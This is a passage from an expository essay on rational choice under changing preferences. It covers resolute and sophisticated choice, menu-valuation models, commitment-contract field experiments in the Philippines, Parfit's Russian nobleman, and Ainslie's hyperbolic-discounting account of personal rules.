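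If the drug can't cause addiction, he tries it and stops. He abstained when all three outcomes were possible, and the only change is that addiction, which he was avoiding, has been removed. A single ranking of outcomes can't produce this pattern, because the best option in a set is still the best after a worse one is removed. Rosa showed the same pattern when she was willing to sign a contract that forced her to return. Hammond concluded that a sophisticated chooser's behaviour needn't correspond to any long-run preference.

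Both before and after he tries the drug, the potential addict ranks trying it and then stopping above abstaining. He would therefore do better by both rankings if he could rely on himself to stop.

### The case for keeping to a plan

In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice as a way to avoid this waste. The obvious objection is that it requires a later self to act against its own preference. At 1:05 Pettigrew can log off or stay on, and he prefers to stay. The plan he made at 1pm doesn't change his options or their outcomes. Someone who woke up at 1:05, already logged on and with the same preferences, would have no reason to log off. This argument assumes separability, the principle that what it is rational to do at any point depends only on what can happen from then on.

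The objection is especially strong if one takes talk of several selves literally. Spohn points out in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* that resolute choice makes no sense among independent players, because one player can't decide what another will do. Resolute choice presupposes that all the selves are one person.

McClennen and David Gauthier reject separability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, they think being rational means following whichever way of deliberating serves one's concerns best, which may not always mean taking the best available action. Someone who knows he always takes the action he prefers has to stay off the site. A resolute person gets his five minutes, and even his 1:05 self prefers that to staying off, so this self benefits from belonging to a person who keeps plans. A critic can answer that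 at 1:05 he has already had that benefit and would like to stay online.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows how much McClennen and Gauthier are prepared to accept. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. By the afternoon the money is already in your account, and drinking will get you nothing but the illness. Knowing this, you may be unable to form the intention. Gauthier and McClennen hold that if you did well to adopt the plan to drink, rationality requires you to carry it out. Many philosophers find this absurd. Your preferences don't change during the story, so the argument for resolution doesn't depend on preference change. Anyone who would refuse to drink therefore needs some other reason to log off at 1:05.

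Pettigrew worries that resolute choice gives past preferences too much weight. On this view, as soon as someone can form a plan for their whole life, they must choose the one that best satisfies their preferences at that moment and follow it exactly until they die. They could form new preferences, but could never rationally act on them if the plan forbade it.

Gauthier proposed a more limited rule in 1994, that a person should adopt a plan they will consider best at every time it covers, if there is one, and keep to it. Pettigrew objects that no such plan exists in cases of temptation. For example, logging on and leaving is best only according to the person's preferences at 1pm, logging on and staying is best only according to those at 1:05, and staying off is never best.

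A weaker test might work better, requiring only that each self prefer the plan to the result of sophisticated choice. The five-minute visit passes, since every self ranks it above staying off. Rosa's plan to leave and return also passes, because both now and later she prefers it to never leaving. A twenty-year-old's plan for their whole life would probably fail, because some later self would have been better off without it. The test therefore resolves much of Pettigrew's worry, though it still requires Rosa to fly home when she would rather settle.

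Michael Bratman thinks the reason to keep to a plan can lie in what the agent will think afterwards. In his view, rational planners stick to a plan unless something is wrong with it, and they consider how they will view their choice when the plan ends. At 1:31 Pettigrew will wish he had left after five minutes, so at 1:05 he has a reason to leave that doesn't come only from a preference he has already lost. Bratman allows that regret is sometimes misguided, but nothing suggests that Pettigrew's would be. Bratman's condition also seems to give the right answer about the toxin, because someone who keeps the million and stays well has nothing to regret.

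This works well for temptation, where the original preferences come back, but not for lasting changes. Rosa expects to be glad if she settles abroad, so the prospect of regret gives her no reason to return. McClennen's rule would still require her to go home, and it's hard to see how she could justify that to herself when the time comes.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resolution matters so much even in cases of temptation. In their example, someone takes a break from writing an important memo to browse the web. No single extra second of browsing prevents the memo from getting done, but enough of them together will. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that this person doesn't need to plan to stop at a particular moment. The person only has to stop in time, by sometimes doing something other than what would be best at that moment. This seems to describe most cases of this kind better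 than Pettigrew's sharp choice at 1:05. But it relies on the person still wanting to finish the memo while they browse. If their preferences have changed so that they now want to go on browsing even if the memo doesn't get done, they no longer have the goal that would make stopping rational.

### One tree, two stories

All three rules rely on a decision tree and the agent's probabilities and utilities at each point of choice. Spohn argues that this information isn't enough, because he thinks sophisticated and resolute choice are each reasonable in some cases and you can't tell from the tree which case you are in. He supports this with two pairs of stories. In each pair, he says, the same tree fits both stories but the sensible way to act differs.

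The first pair concerns changes of belief, and the payoffs are as follows.

| | He has the disease, or the train leaves at 8 | He doesn't have it, or the train leaves at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the treatment, or goes to the station early | 2 | −2 |
| Refuses the treatment, or goes late | −10 | 2 |

In the medical story, Spohn has an even chance of having a disease. The treatment works if he has it and has unpleasant side effects if he doesn't. Without more information, treatment is worth 0 and refusing it −4. A test that costs almost nothing has a 50% chance of showing whether he has the disease, and otherwise tells him nothing. If it shows him, he'll choose correctly and get 2, so the test is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. That is more than the 0 he can expect from treatment without the test, so he should take the test.

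In the other story, Spohn has to catch a train that leaves at either 8 or 11, with equal probability. He could write both times down tonight. If he doesn't, there is a 50% chance that by morning he'll have forgotten one of them and will feel certain of the other. He is equally likely to forget either time. Spohn thinks it's obvious that he should write them down and go early, and that the decision tree is exactly the same as for the test.

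He is right about what to do, but his decision tree is wrong, at least if forgetting works in the ordinary way. For the trees to match, he has to assume that he only ever forgets the false time.

| In the morning he is | Spohn's figures: train at 8 | Spohn's figures: train at 11 | Forgetting at random: train at 8 | Forgetting at random: train at 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| certain of 8 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
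| certain of 11 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| unsure | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If what he forgets is independent of when the train leaves, the loss comes from the mornings when he is wrongly certain of 11. Being certain of 11 contributes 0.125 × (−10) + 0.125 × 2 = −1, and the other two rows contribute 0. Leaving the times unwritten therefore lowers expected utility by 1, whereas the medical test raises it by 1. Ordinary expected utility explains the different advice by the different probabilities in the two cases.

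Spohn concedes that forgetting doesn't usually work as it does in his story. But if he accepts his own figures, leaving the times unwritten gains 1, just as the test does. His failing memory would then be as useful as a timetable, and he shouldn't write the times down. So this pair doesn't show that anything is missing from the tree.

The other pair involves a change of preference with no change of information, so it doesn't depend on those figures. The agent now prefers one option, which they value at 1, to another, which they value at 0. They can protect this preference and act on it, or expose it to something with an even chance of reversing it.

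In one story, Spohn is reading a beautiful travel brochure late at night and wants to buy a trip for €3,000. He can decide to go straight to the agency in the morning, or sleep on it and see whether the excitement lasts. In the other, he is about to walk down a street where hawkers sell ornate goods he thinks are worth less than €5. He can ignore the hawkers, or listen and risk being talked into buying. Spohn thinks neither story has an objectively right answer, but a reasonable person might well sleep on the trip and ignore the hawkers.

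The tree can't justify both decisions. By his present utilities, protecting the preference is worth 1, and exposing it to change is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A sophisticated chooser therefore ignores the hawkers and also goes straight to the agency. A resolute chooser buys the trip too, even if he sleeps first, because that is the plan he likes best tonight.

One could object that the brochure really affects his beliefs, by making him expect to enjoy the trip more than he will. Sleeping on it would then correct a mistake, and the tree should include that. Spohn admits that someone could redraw his examples more finely, but thinks subtler examples would bring the problem back. The objection has some force against the brochure example, since it's hard to be excited about a holiday without expecting to enjoy it. But it seems unlikely that people lose enthusiasm only when they correct a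 belief.

Spohn suggests that the decision tree leaves out whether the later self will be better or worse placed to judge. He would trust his later self more about the trip after a night's sleep, but less about ornaments after ten minutes with a persistent hawker. Most people would rather decide when sober than when excited, but someone who has learned to value their rare excitements might think they judge better when excited. Spohn doesn't work out how a decision rule should take account of how well the later self can judge, and says that doing so would be much harder than showing the need for it.

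Spohn's suggestion explains why resolution seems so reasonable in the website example. Few people think they judge the value of their afternoon best while scrolling. Some philosophers go further and hold that what a person wants under temptation doesn't come from their true self and so doesn't count at all. Spohn's idea is less drastic, and it applies more widely because it allows a changed preference to deserve more trust as well as less.

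Rosa's case is harder because after two years she'll know far more about life abroad, but she may also have forgotten how much it mattered to see her parents every week. If she thinks her later self will be the better judge, she can leave now and let that self decide whether to come back, even though she currently ranks settling last. If she thinks her later self will be the worse judge, she has a reason to stay home, or to go and stick to a plan to return. She has to make this judgement now, by her current standards, and in two years she may well think she judged her later self unfairly.

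## Binding a later self and keeping options open

If Rosa expects her later self to judge badly, she can sign a contract that forces her to come home after two years. If she expects it to judge well, she can buy an open ticket and decide later. The contract is a commitment, a step taken now that removes an option a later self would take or makes it less attractive. The ticket preserves options for a later self whose wishes she can't yet predict.

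A sophisticated chooser can use a commitment to get an outcome that he couldn't get by prediction alone. Pettigrew adds an earlier choice to the website example. At 12:59 he can install an app that will log him off after five minutes. Without the app he stays off the site, as before, but with it he can safely visit for five minutes. He should install it if the short visit, even with the app's drawbacks, is better than staying off. He doesn't have to be resolute at 1:05, because he no longer has a decision to make. But the app would still log him off if a friend sent him urgent news at 1:04.

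### Two ways to value a menu

Economists compare the two responses by asking how people rank menus, which are sets of options from which they will later choose one. If an agent's preferences are fixed and known, a menu is worth the same as its best option, so adding an option never hurts and helps only if it is better than everything already there.

The economist David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied agents who never rank a menu below a smaller one that it contains, but who may rank two menus combined above each of them separately. He proved that such an agent chooses as if it were uncertain about its future tastes. If *s* stands for a taste the agent might turn out to have, the value of a menu *A* is

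$$V(A) = \sum_s P(s)\,\max_{x \in A} U(x, s).$$

Suppose a diner picks a restaurant in the morning and a meal at lunchtime, when she is equally likely to want a salad or a burger. If she wants a salad, a salad is worth 5 to her and a burger 2. If she wants a burger, a salad is worth 1 and a burger 4. A restaurant that serves only salad is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, and one that serves only burgers is also worth 3. One that serves both is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5, because she can wait to see what she wants.

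Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, model a diner who would rather have fewer options. In the morning she prefers the healthy meal, but she knows that she'll crave the burger at lunchtime. Their formula uses two utility functions. The first, *u*, gives her ranking of meals when she can commit to one in advance, and the second, *v*, measures how tempting each meal is when it is on the menu:

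$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] \;-\; \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

She orders the meal with the highest *u* + *v*. The cost of self-control is the gap between the highest *v* on the menu and the *v* of the meal she orders. Suppose the salad has *u* = 5 and *v* = 0, and the burger has *u* = 2 and *v* = 2. A menu with only one meal requires no self-control, so salad alone is worth 5 and burger alone is worth 2. With both on the menu, she orders the salad, because its total is 5 and the burger's is 4. But resisting the burger lowers the menu's value by 2, from 5 to 3.

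| Menu | Diner unsure what she'll want | Diner who expects temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 3 | 5 |
| Burger only | 3 | 2 |
| Both | 4.5 | 3 |

The second diner would give up to 2 to eat somewhere without burgers, although she would order the salad in either place. A purely sophisticated chooser would give up nothing to remove an option it wasn't going to take. If the burger were more tempting, with *v* = 4, its total would be 6 and the second diner would order it. The menu would then be worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as the burger alone.

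Gul and Pesendorfer stress that their diner's preferences don't change between morning and lunchtime. At both times she wants to eat well and not be tempted, so they can say she is unambiguously better off without the burger. In Strotz's model, by contrast, removing the burger helps the morning self and harms the lunchtime self, so it isn't a clear improvement. But Gul and Pesendorfer reach their verdict by assessing menus as the diner sees them in the morning. Her lunchtime craving counts only as a drawback of a menu. That seems right for a craving, but it would be harder to accept if she had stopped believing in healthy food.

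The two models agree only for an agent that values every menu by its best option, as if it had fixed, known preferences. Kreps assumes that combining two menus gives one at least as good as either menu alone, while Gul and Pesendorfer assume that the combined menu is never better than the better of the two, or worse than the worse. Most people presumably want flexibility about some things and commitment about others. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) allows for this by extending Kreps's analysis to agents that prefer commitment in some contingencies.

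### What each response assumes

Both diners may feel the same desire for a burger at noon, but they view that desire differently beforehand. The first thinks that wanting a burger makes it the better lunch, so she leaves the choice to her later self. The second thinks the salad is better whatever she feels like at noon.

Keeping options open therefore makes sense for an agent that doesn't know what it will want and thinks its later wishes will deserve to be followed. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, since someone may be unsure whether a craving will come and still not want to give in to it. An agent has reason to bind itself if it expects to choose worse later, by a standard it thinks should prevail, and believes its later self is unlikely to have a good reason to depart from the plan.

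Rosa can calculate whether to sign a contract that commits her to coming home. By her present utilities, leaving and returning is worth 6, never leaving 5 and settling abroad 4. Suppose there is a probability *p* that she'll find something abroad, such as work she couldn't do at home, that makes settling worth 9 by her present standards. Without the contract she'll settle in either case, so leaving is worth 9*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 5*p*. With it she'll come home in either case, so leaving is worth 6. She should sign if *p* is below 0.4 and keep her options open if it is higher. If she also gives some weight to what her later self will want, the case for signing is weaker.

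A commitment that penalizes an option instead of removing it needs a further assumption, that the penalty will be large enough to deter the later self. Someone who promises to pay $10 for each missed run has to know that the threat of losing $10 will be enough to make them run. If it isn't, they'll miss the run and lose the money too.

### Commitment in the field

To test whether people want commitments, researchers have offered them contracts that restrict them and give them nothing in return. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank in the Philippines that offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or balance the client had chosen. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, but 202 clients, or 28 percent, opened one. Most of them also paid a small fee for a locked money box that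 only the bank had the key to.

After a year, savings in the group offered the account had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in a control group, a gain equal to 81 percent of initial savings, though the estimate is imprecise. The bank also visited a third group and encouraged them to save, but didn't offer them the account. Compared with this group, clients offered the account were more likely to have increased their savings, but the difference in average savings growth was not statistically significant. Some clients may also have opened the account to protect their money from relatives' requests rather than from their own later wishes.

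Smoking is a better test, because the contract is clearly meant to overcome the smoker's own craving. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) ran an experiment with the same bank, which offered smokers an account that paid no interest. A bank employee usually visited every week to collect deposits. After six months, clients took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. Of 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 signed, and by the end they had deposited an average of about what they would have spent on six months of cigarettes.

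Giné and colleagues then gave a surprise test at twelve months, when nobody had money at stake. Smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, about one in ten of whom passed. That is a large effect for smoking, but it is unclear how much of it came from the contract itself. In the largest wave of the experiment, if we count everyone without a test result as a smoker, 18.4 percent of signers passed, compared with 10.7 percent of those who turned the contract down and 8.5 percent of the control group. Fewer than one in ten of those offered the contract had signed, so about two thirds of the difference between the offered group and the control group came from people who never signed. This could be chance, though Giné and colleagues also suggest that the offer alone may have made quitting seem more feasible.

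Two thirds of the smokers who signed failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. *When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) looked for the same pattern in savings. In the study, 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines received a savings plan for a coming expense. Half were also offered an account that required a fixed deposit every week or two, with a penalty for default that they set themselves. Of those offered the account, 27 percent opened it. The offer raised bank savings by an average of 429 pesos across everyone who received it, about three times the effect of an account that only restricted withdrawals. But 55 percent of those who opened the account defaulted and paid a penalty of roughly a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came straight after the opening deposit, before the person had saved any more.

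John doubts that bad luck explains the defaults, because most clients either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the whole plan. She argues that many savers were only partly sophisticated. They knew they had trouble saving but underestimated it, so they chose penalties too small to change what they did. By her measure, people who understood their problem better were less likely to sign up, but when they did, they set higher penalties and defaulted less.

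Some people who accept commitment contracts seem not to be solving a self-control problem. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) asked 1,248 members of an American gym to choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they came often enough over the next four weeks. The second offer can never pay more than the first, so the only reason to take it is to put pressure on oneself. When the target was 12 visits, 49 percent took it. But members could also choose to receive the $80 only if they came *fewer* than a given number of times, and between 27 and 34 percent did, depending on the number. About half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less, and it's hard to think of a health plan that requires both. Carrera and colleagues attribute these choices to many people misjudging what such offers are worth.

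Members randomly assigned the 12-visit incentive went to the gym about 3.5 more times. But according to a model fitted to members' forecasts and behaviour, those who took the contracts were worse off by about $8 to $19 each on average. Some missed the target and lost the money, while others put off going and then crammed in visits at the end. Fewer members wanted the contracts when the researchers showed them their own attendance records and told them that people at this gym tended to overestimate their attendance. This fits John's finding that people who know themselves better are more wary of penalties.

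Several smokers who failed the test said they had cut down, so missing a target isn't always a loss. But these experiments suggest that a commitment can be in demand, or even work on average, without helping the people who choose it. To pick a good commitment you have to predict your later self accurately, and many people who need one can't. A weaker commitment may suit them better. In an experiment with men at high risk of HIV in Malawi, Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (2025) found that most of those who staked money on getting tested lost it, whereas ordinary appointments more than doubled testing rates. The appointments worked mainly for men who had wanted a commitment.

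### Ulysses and the Russian nobleman

In these studies, the earlier self's preferences are the standard, and the later self is a problem to be managed. Few smokers who want to quit would object to that approach. The usual model here is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens even though their song lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to ignore him if he asks to be released. When the song begins, he begs them to untie him, but they pull the ropes tighter.

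Hardly anyone thinks the crew wrong Ulysses by keeping him tied to the mast. The song takes away his judgement for a few minutes, but both before and after it he wants to live. His case has the same structure as the website example, in which Pettigrew's rankings at 1:00 and 1:31 agree and only the one in between differs.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he does ask, she should regard him as a corrupted later self, not as the husband to whom she made the promise.

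Suppose that in middle age he does ask. After years of running the estate and reading and arguing about politics, he thinks that breaking it up would ruin the peasants too. His judgment isn't impaired, and his new view isn't a passing one. If he is still the man to whom his wife made the promise, it's unclear why he can't release her from it, since people can usually release others from promises made to them. If he isn't that man, it's unclear what right a young man who no longer exists has to dispose of the older man's property. The wife may feel, as Parfit suggests, that only the young man could release her. But then she is taking one person's side against another rather than helping her husband control himself.

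The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses the central figure of the theory of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). For Elster, people bind themselves when they decide now to set something in motion in the outside world in order to make a later decision more likely. That excludes resolutions and personal rules, which nothing outside the agent enforces. Ulysses isn't fully rational, because a fully rational person wouldn't need to be tied up, but he knows his weakness and plans around it. Elster thought this was often the best that imperfectly rational people could do, and he extended the idea to societies that bind themselves with constitutions.

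In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he withdrew much of that extension. He now argued that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, such as political opponents or later generations, and that a society has no single self that could bind itself as Ulysses does. He also gave more attention to cases where binding is impossible or unwise, as when rigid rules do harm in an emergency. His doubts were mainly about politics, but they seem to apply to the nobleman as well. The more the middle-aged landowner resembles a different person with views of his own, the more the document resembles a constitution imposed on later citizens who had no vote on it.

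One way to state the objection is that the young nobleman dominates the older one. Republican political philosophers such as Philip Pettit understand domination as subjection to a power one can't control. The young nobleman decides what the older one may do with his land, and the older man can't bargain with him, vote him out or answer his arguments. Ulysses is also powerless at the mast, but he has no considered view that the ropes keep him from acting on.

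However, nearly every important choice constrains a later self. Someone who has a child at twenty or spends an inheritance at thirty will have fewer options later, and we don't usually call that domination. The difference may lie in the aim. A person who spends the money wants what it buys, and the lost options are a side effect. The nobleman makes his arrangement in order to override his later judgement, and he would have no reason to make it if he expected his views to stay the same.

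Pettigrew thinks the answer depends on whose autonomy matters. Many theorists hold that taking away an option someone would have chosen reduces their autonomy. If autonomy belongs to each self, even the app that logs him off reduces it. If it belongs to the whole person, he can count as autonomous because he has chosen a course he will largely endorse. This second view defends Ulysses and the app, but not obviously the nobleman, who might regret the document for the second half of his life.

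Sympathy for the peasants may also distort our judgement of the case. A conservative heir who expects to become a socialist might tie up the estate so that he can never give it away. If this seems sinister while the original story seems noble, we are judging the politics rather than the binding. Perhaps the peasants have a right to the land. The document would then be justified because it gives them what he owes them, not because the young man has authority over his older self.

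The nobleman could have asked his wife for a weaker promise. The document as first written let him change his mind if she agreed, and only her promise removed that option. She might instead have promised to refuse at first, but to consent if he still wanted the land a year later and could explain what had changed his mind. The Philippine savings accounts made similar exceptions, letting clients withdraw early if they produced a hospital bill, a family member's death certificate or proof that they were moving away. A bank clerk can check such documents, but the nobleman's wife would have to judge whether her husband had reasoned his way to his new opinions or grown comfortable. If she still shared his youthful ideals, she might never find his reasons good enough.

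## Bargaining between present and future selves

The nobleman needed a legal document and his wife's promise, and the Philippine smokers needed a bank. But people also keep some resolutions that nothing outside them enforces. The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains this by comparing a person's successive selves to countries at war that share an interest in avoiding nuclear weapons. The selves want different things, but each has something to lose if cooperation breaks down.

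In *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?*, Ainslie (2007) takes this idea of limited warfare from the economist Thomas Schelling. In 1978 Schelling also proposed "egonomics", the study of how people manage themselves. He described a dieter or smoker as two selves who take turns in command, and listed tactics that one self can use against the other, such as commitments, delays and clear-cut rules. Ainslie adds a theory of why the selves disagree and how a rule that nobody enforces can influence what a person does.

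### How delay reverses a preference

On Ainslie's theory, the selves disagree because of the way people discount delayed rewards. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, gives the formula

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where *A* is what a reward would be worth immediately, *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. This is the formula for hyperbolic discounting, with its steep early fall in value.

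Suppose Tomas can stay up to watch a television programme, which is worth 5 to him at once, or go to bed and feel rested, which is worth 8 a day later. Let *k* be 1 per day. When the programme starts, staying up is worth 5 and going to bed is worth 8/2 = 4, so he stays up. Three days earlier, staying up was worth 5/4 = 1.25 and going to bed 8/5 = 1.6, so he planned to go to bed. In general, with *D* days to go, he prefers bed when

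$$\frac{8}{2+D} > \frac{5}{1+D}, \quad\text{that is, when } D > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

His preference reverses sixteen hours before the programme, although he learns nothing new about television or sleep. If he discounted exponentially, with value halving each day, he would still prefer to stay up when the night came, by 5 to 4. But he would also have preferred it three days earlier, by 0.625 to 0.5, so he would never have planned to go to bed.

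Ainslie found evidence of such reversals in birds. In *Impulse Control in Pigeons* (1974), ten pigeons could peck a key to get a little food at once, or leave it alone and get more later. Most pecked on over 95 percent of trials. Ainslie then let them peck a key of a different colour earlier in the trial, and doing so kept the first key from becoming available. Only three of the ten pecked the early key consistently, and they ignored it when it had no such effect. It's hard to explain why those three committed themselves to waiting unless they ranked the two rewards differently when both were further off in time.

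People show the same pattern with money. Ainslie and Monterosso, in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, cite a 1995 experiment by Kirby and Herrnstein in which more than 90 percent of participants switched from a smaller, earlier sum to a larger, later one as the delay to both grew. But Ainslie (2021), in *Willpower with and without effort*, acknowledges that exponential curves fit the financial choices of about half of adults better than hyperbolic ones. He thinks these people have learned to compensate for an innate tendency to discount hyperbolically. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because both patient and impatient choices are then consistent with that tendency.

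### Five choices at once

Suppose the programme is on every third night, and tonight Tomas has to make one choice that covers several nights. Psychologists call this bundling. If the discounted values of the rewards simply add up, the totals are as follows.

| Nights in the bundle | Stay up every time | Go to bed every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 6.96 | 6.60 |
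| 4 | 7.46 | 7.33 |
| 5 | 7.85 | 7.90 |

If he goes to bed tonight, he loses 1 unit of value. He gains a little by going to bed on each later night, because he views those nights from a distance. Over a bundle of four nights, the gains fall just short of the loss, but over five they narrowly outweigh it. Bundling would not help an exponential discounter, who would value staying up over going to bed by the same ratio of 5 to 4 for every night.

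But nobody makes Tomas choose for all five nights, and he can think of something better. If he stays up tonight and goes to bed on the other four nights, the total is 8.90. "Just this once" beats perfect discipline by exactly the 1 he would have given up tonight. Whatever his later selves do, tonight's self gains by staying up:

| Value to tonight's self | Later selves go to bed | Later selves stay up |
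|---|---|---|
| Goes to bed | 7.90 | 6.85 |
| Stays up | 8.90 | 7.85 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all of them prefer everyone cooperating to everyone defecting. When the same players meet repeatedly, they may cooperate because a player who defects now would lose the others' cooperation later. Each of Tomas's selves plays only once, so nobody can punish tonight's self for staying up. Ainslie therefore needs some other consequence that would deter a self from defecting.

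Ainslie illustrates this bargaining with a game for a lecture audience. Members take turns to say "cooperate", which earns everyone in the room a dime, or "defect", which earns the speaker alone a dollar. The game stops at an unpredictable point after at least twenty turns. Cooperating costs a player 90 cents, so it pays only if it persuades more than nine later players to cooperate. Nobody has a reason to punish a defector who won't play again. But each player uses the earlier moves to guess what later players will do, so a defection can end a run of cooperation as effectively as a punishment would. When Ainslie ran the game, players' concern for how they looked to others affected their choices, so the game is better as an illustration than as evidence.

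### Personal rules and bright lines

A personal rule creates the bundle by making tonight's choice evidence about later ones. If Tomas has resolved to go to bed on time but stays up, he can infer that he probably won't keep the resolution next time either. In the extreme case, where he expects all his later choices to match tonight's, he is choosing between 7.90 and 7.85, so he goes to bed.

Tomas needn't be so sure that going to bed tonight will influence his later choices if he looks further ahead. Suppose he expects his later selves either to keep the rule every time or never to keep it. If he considers five nights, going to bed tonight is worthwhile only if it raises the probability that they will keep it by about 95 percentage points. If he considers ten, about 60 points is enough. He also must not know which night will be the last. If he did, he would stay up that night because he would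 have no later choices to protect. Knowing this, he would have no reason to keep the rule the night before, and so on back to tonight.

The rule also has to define what counts as breaking it. Tomas can always find something special about tonight, and if he really believes that an exception won't affect his later choices, he can have the 8.90. Ainslie allows that a smoker might safely permit herself a cigarette on her birthday, because birthdays are rare and she can't invent one. An exception for stressful days would soon apply to most days. "No cigarettes" can be easier to keep than "not too many" because it is a bright line, a boundary that leaves little room for such arguments. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, add that a rule's effectiveness depends on how well the person remembers their lapses, because someone who forgets or explains away a broken resolution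 can't treat it as a warning.

Bright lines also make a lapse more damaging. If a recovering alcoholic takes one drink as proof that her resolution has failed, she has less reason to refuse the next. Ainslie cites an experiment that gave alcoholic volunteers either alcoholic punch or an indistinguishable placebo. Believing they had drunk alcohol made them crave more, but the alcohol itself did not. He interprets the advice to stay sober one day at a time as a way to start again with a promise small enough to believe. People can also turn a single failure into an unhelpful rule. A student who tries to speak in class and loses her nerve may decide that she can't talk in class, so that further failures there won't undermine her confidence elsewhere.

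### What the experiments show

Ainslie claims that people become more patient when a single choice settles a whole series, and also when they merely see a choice as a sign of later ones. The two claims need separate evidence.

In 2001, Kirby and Guastello had students choose between a smaller amount of money immediately and a larger amount a week later, for each of five weeks. One group chose afresh each week. A second group did the same, but the experimenters suggested to them that their first choice might indicate what they would choose later. A third group's first choice settled all five weeks. The third group picked the larger amounts substantially more often than students who chose week by week, and the difference was greater when the reward was pizza instead of money. The suggestion alone also made students more patient, but by less.

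Hofmeyr, Ainslie, Charlton and Ross later used the same three conditions with choices two weeks apart. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* reports that smokers became significantly more patient when the experimenters told them that people often stick with their first choice, but that they would be free to change theirs. Rats, which can't be influenced by verbal suggestion, also picked the larger, later reward more often when one choice settled three trials. A systematic review, *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, covers four bundling experiments, three of which reduced discounting.

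The evidence that bundling works is fairly good, though not extensive. A bundle of five payments also contains more money than a single payment, which could itself make people more patient. *Choice bundling, unpacked* (Stein and Madden, 2021) set out to separate the two effects. The formula predicts a bundling effect even without the extra money. If we divide all of Tomas's rewards by five, going to bed still has the higher value over five nights but not over four.

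The evidence about self-prediction is weaker. Telling people that a first choice tends to predict later ones may also hint at which choice the experimenter approves of. When Ainslie asked people who were trying to break a bad habit whether backsliding today would make it harder to resist tomorrow, they were almost as likely to say no as yes. He concludes that people notice little about how their own willpower works. That may be true, but the answers still fit poorly with his theory that people resist temptation because they see today's choice as a precedent.

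### Cause or evidence

Michael Bratman raised a different difficulty in *Planning and Temptation* (1996). Going to bed tonight doesn't cause Tomas to go to bed three nights from now. At most it is evidence about what he'll do then, and it seems irrational to give up something you want just to get good news about yourself. Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, compares this to Newcomb's problem, in which someone turns down $1,000 because people who do so usually find that a good predictor has already left them a million. Holton also mentions an experiment in which people kept their hands in cold water for longer if this indicated a strong heart, although doing so couldn't strengthen their hearts.

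Ainslie replies that today's choice does affect later ones, by changing what the person expects. If Tomas goes to bed tonight, he'll have more confidence in his rule next time, and so more to lose by breaking it than if he had stayed up. Holton points out another difference from the cold-water case. The people in that case wanted evidence of something separate from what they were doing, but someone who doesn't smoke in order to see herself as a person who can refrain really is refraining.

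Ainslie supports his view with a thought experiment devised by his colleague John Monterosso. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that, whatever she does today, she'll smoke a pack a day from tomorrow. Resisting today's cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel says instead that she'll never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. Lecture audiences agree that she has no incentive to resist in either case, which suggests that she normally resists for the sake of her later choices. This seems right, but it doesn't answer Bratman, because fixing her future removes both any effect of today's cigarette on her later choices and any evidence it might give about them. We therefore can't tell from the story which of the two mattered.

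The reply succeeds if Tomas's confidence really depends on what he does tonight. If his future conduct depends instead on traits he already has and can't change, going to bed would only reveal them, and Bratman's objection stands. Whether such evidence could still give him a reason to cooperate depends on how decision theory should treat correlated choices.

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) gives personal rules a different basis. Suppose someone has a policy of drinking one glass of wine at dinner but, halfway through the meal, values a second glass just this once. Bratman thinks the policy has a better claim to express where the person stands, because it organises their life over time while the passing preference guides only the present moment. This holds even if breaking the policy tonight would have no effect on any other dinner. His account avoids the problem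 about evidence, but it favours long-standing policies over new preferences that might deserve to replace them.

### When the earlier self doesn't come back

Ainslie's model suits temptations because the same conflict recurs. Each time, Tomas has future nights at stake, and he wants to protect them while they are still far off. Rosa will decide only once whether to come home. By then she'll want to settle abroad, and she'll have no later homecomings to protect. She might worry that breaking this plan will make her trust her other plans less, but that will matter little compared with the life she'll prefer by then. Her earlier self can't reward her for returning or punish her for staying.

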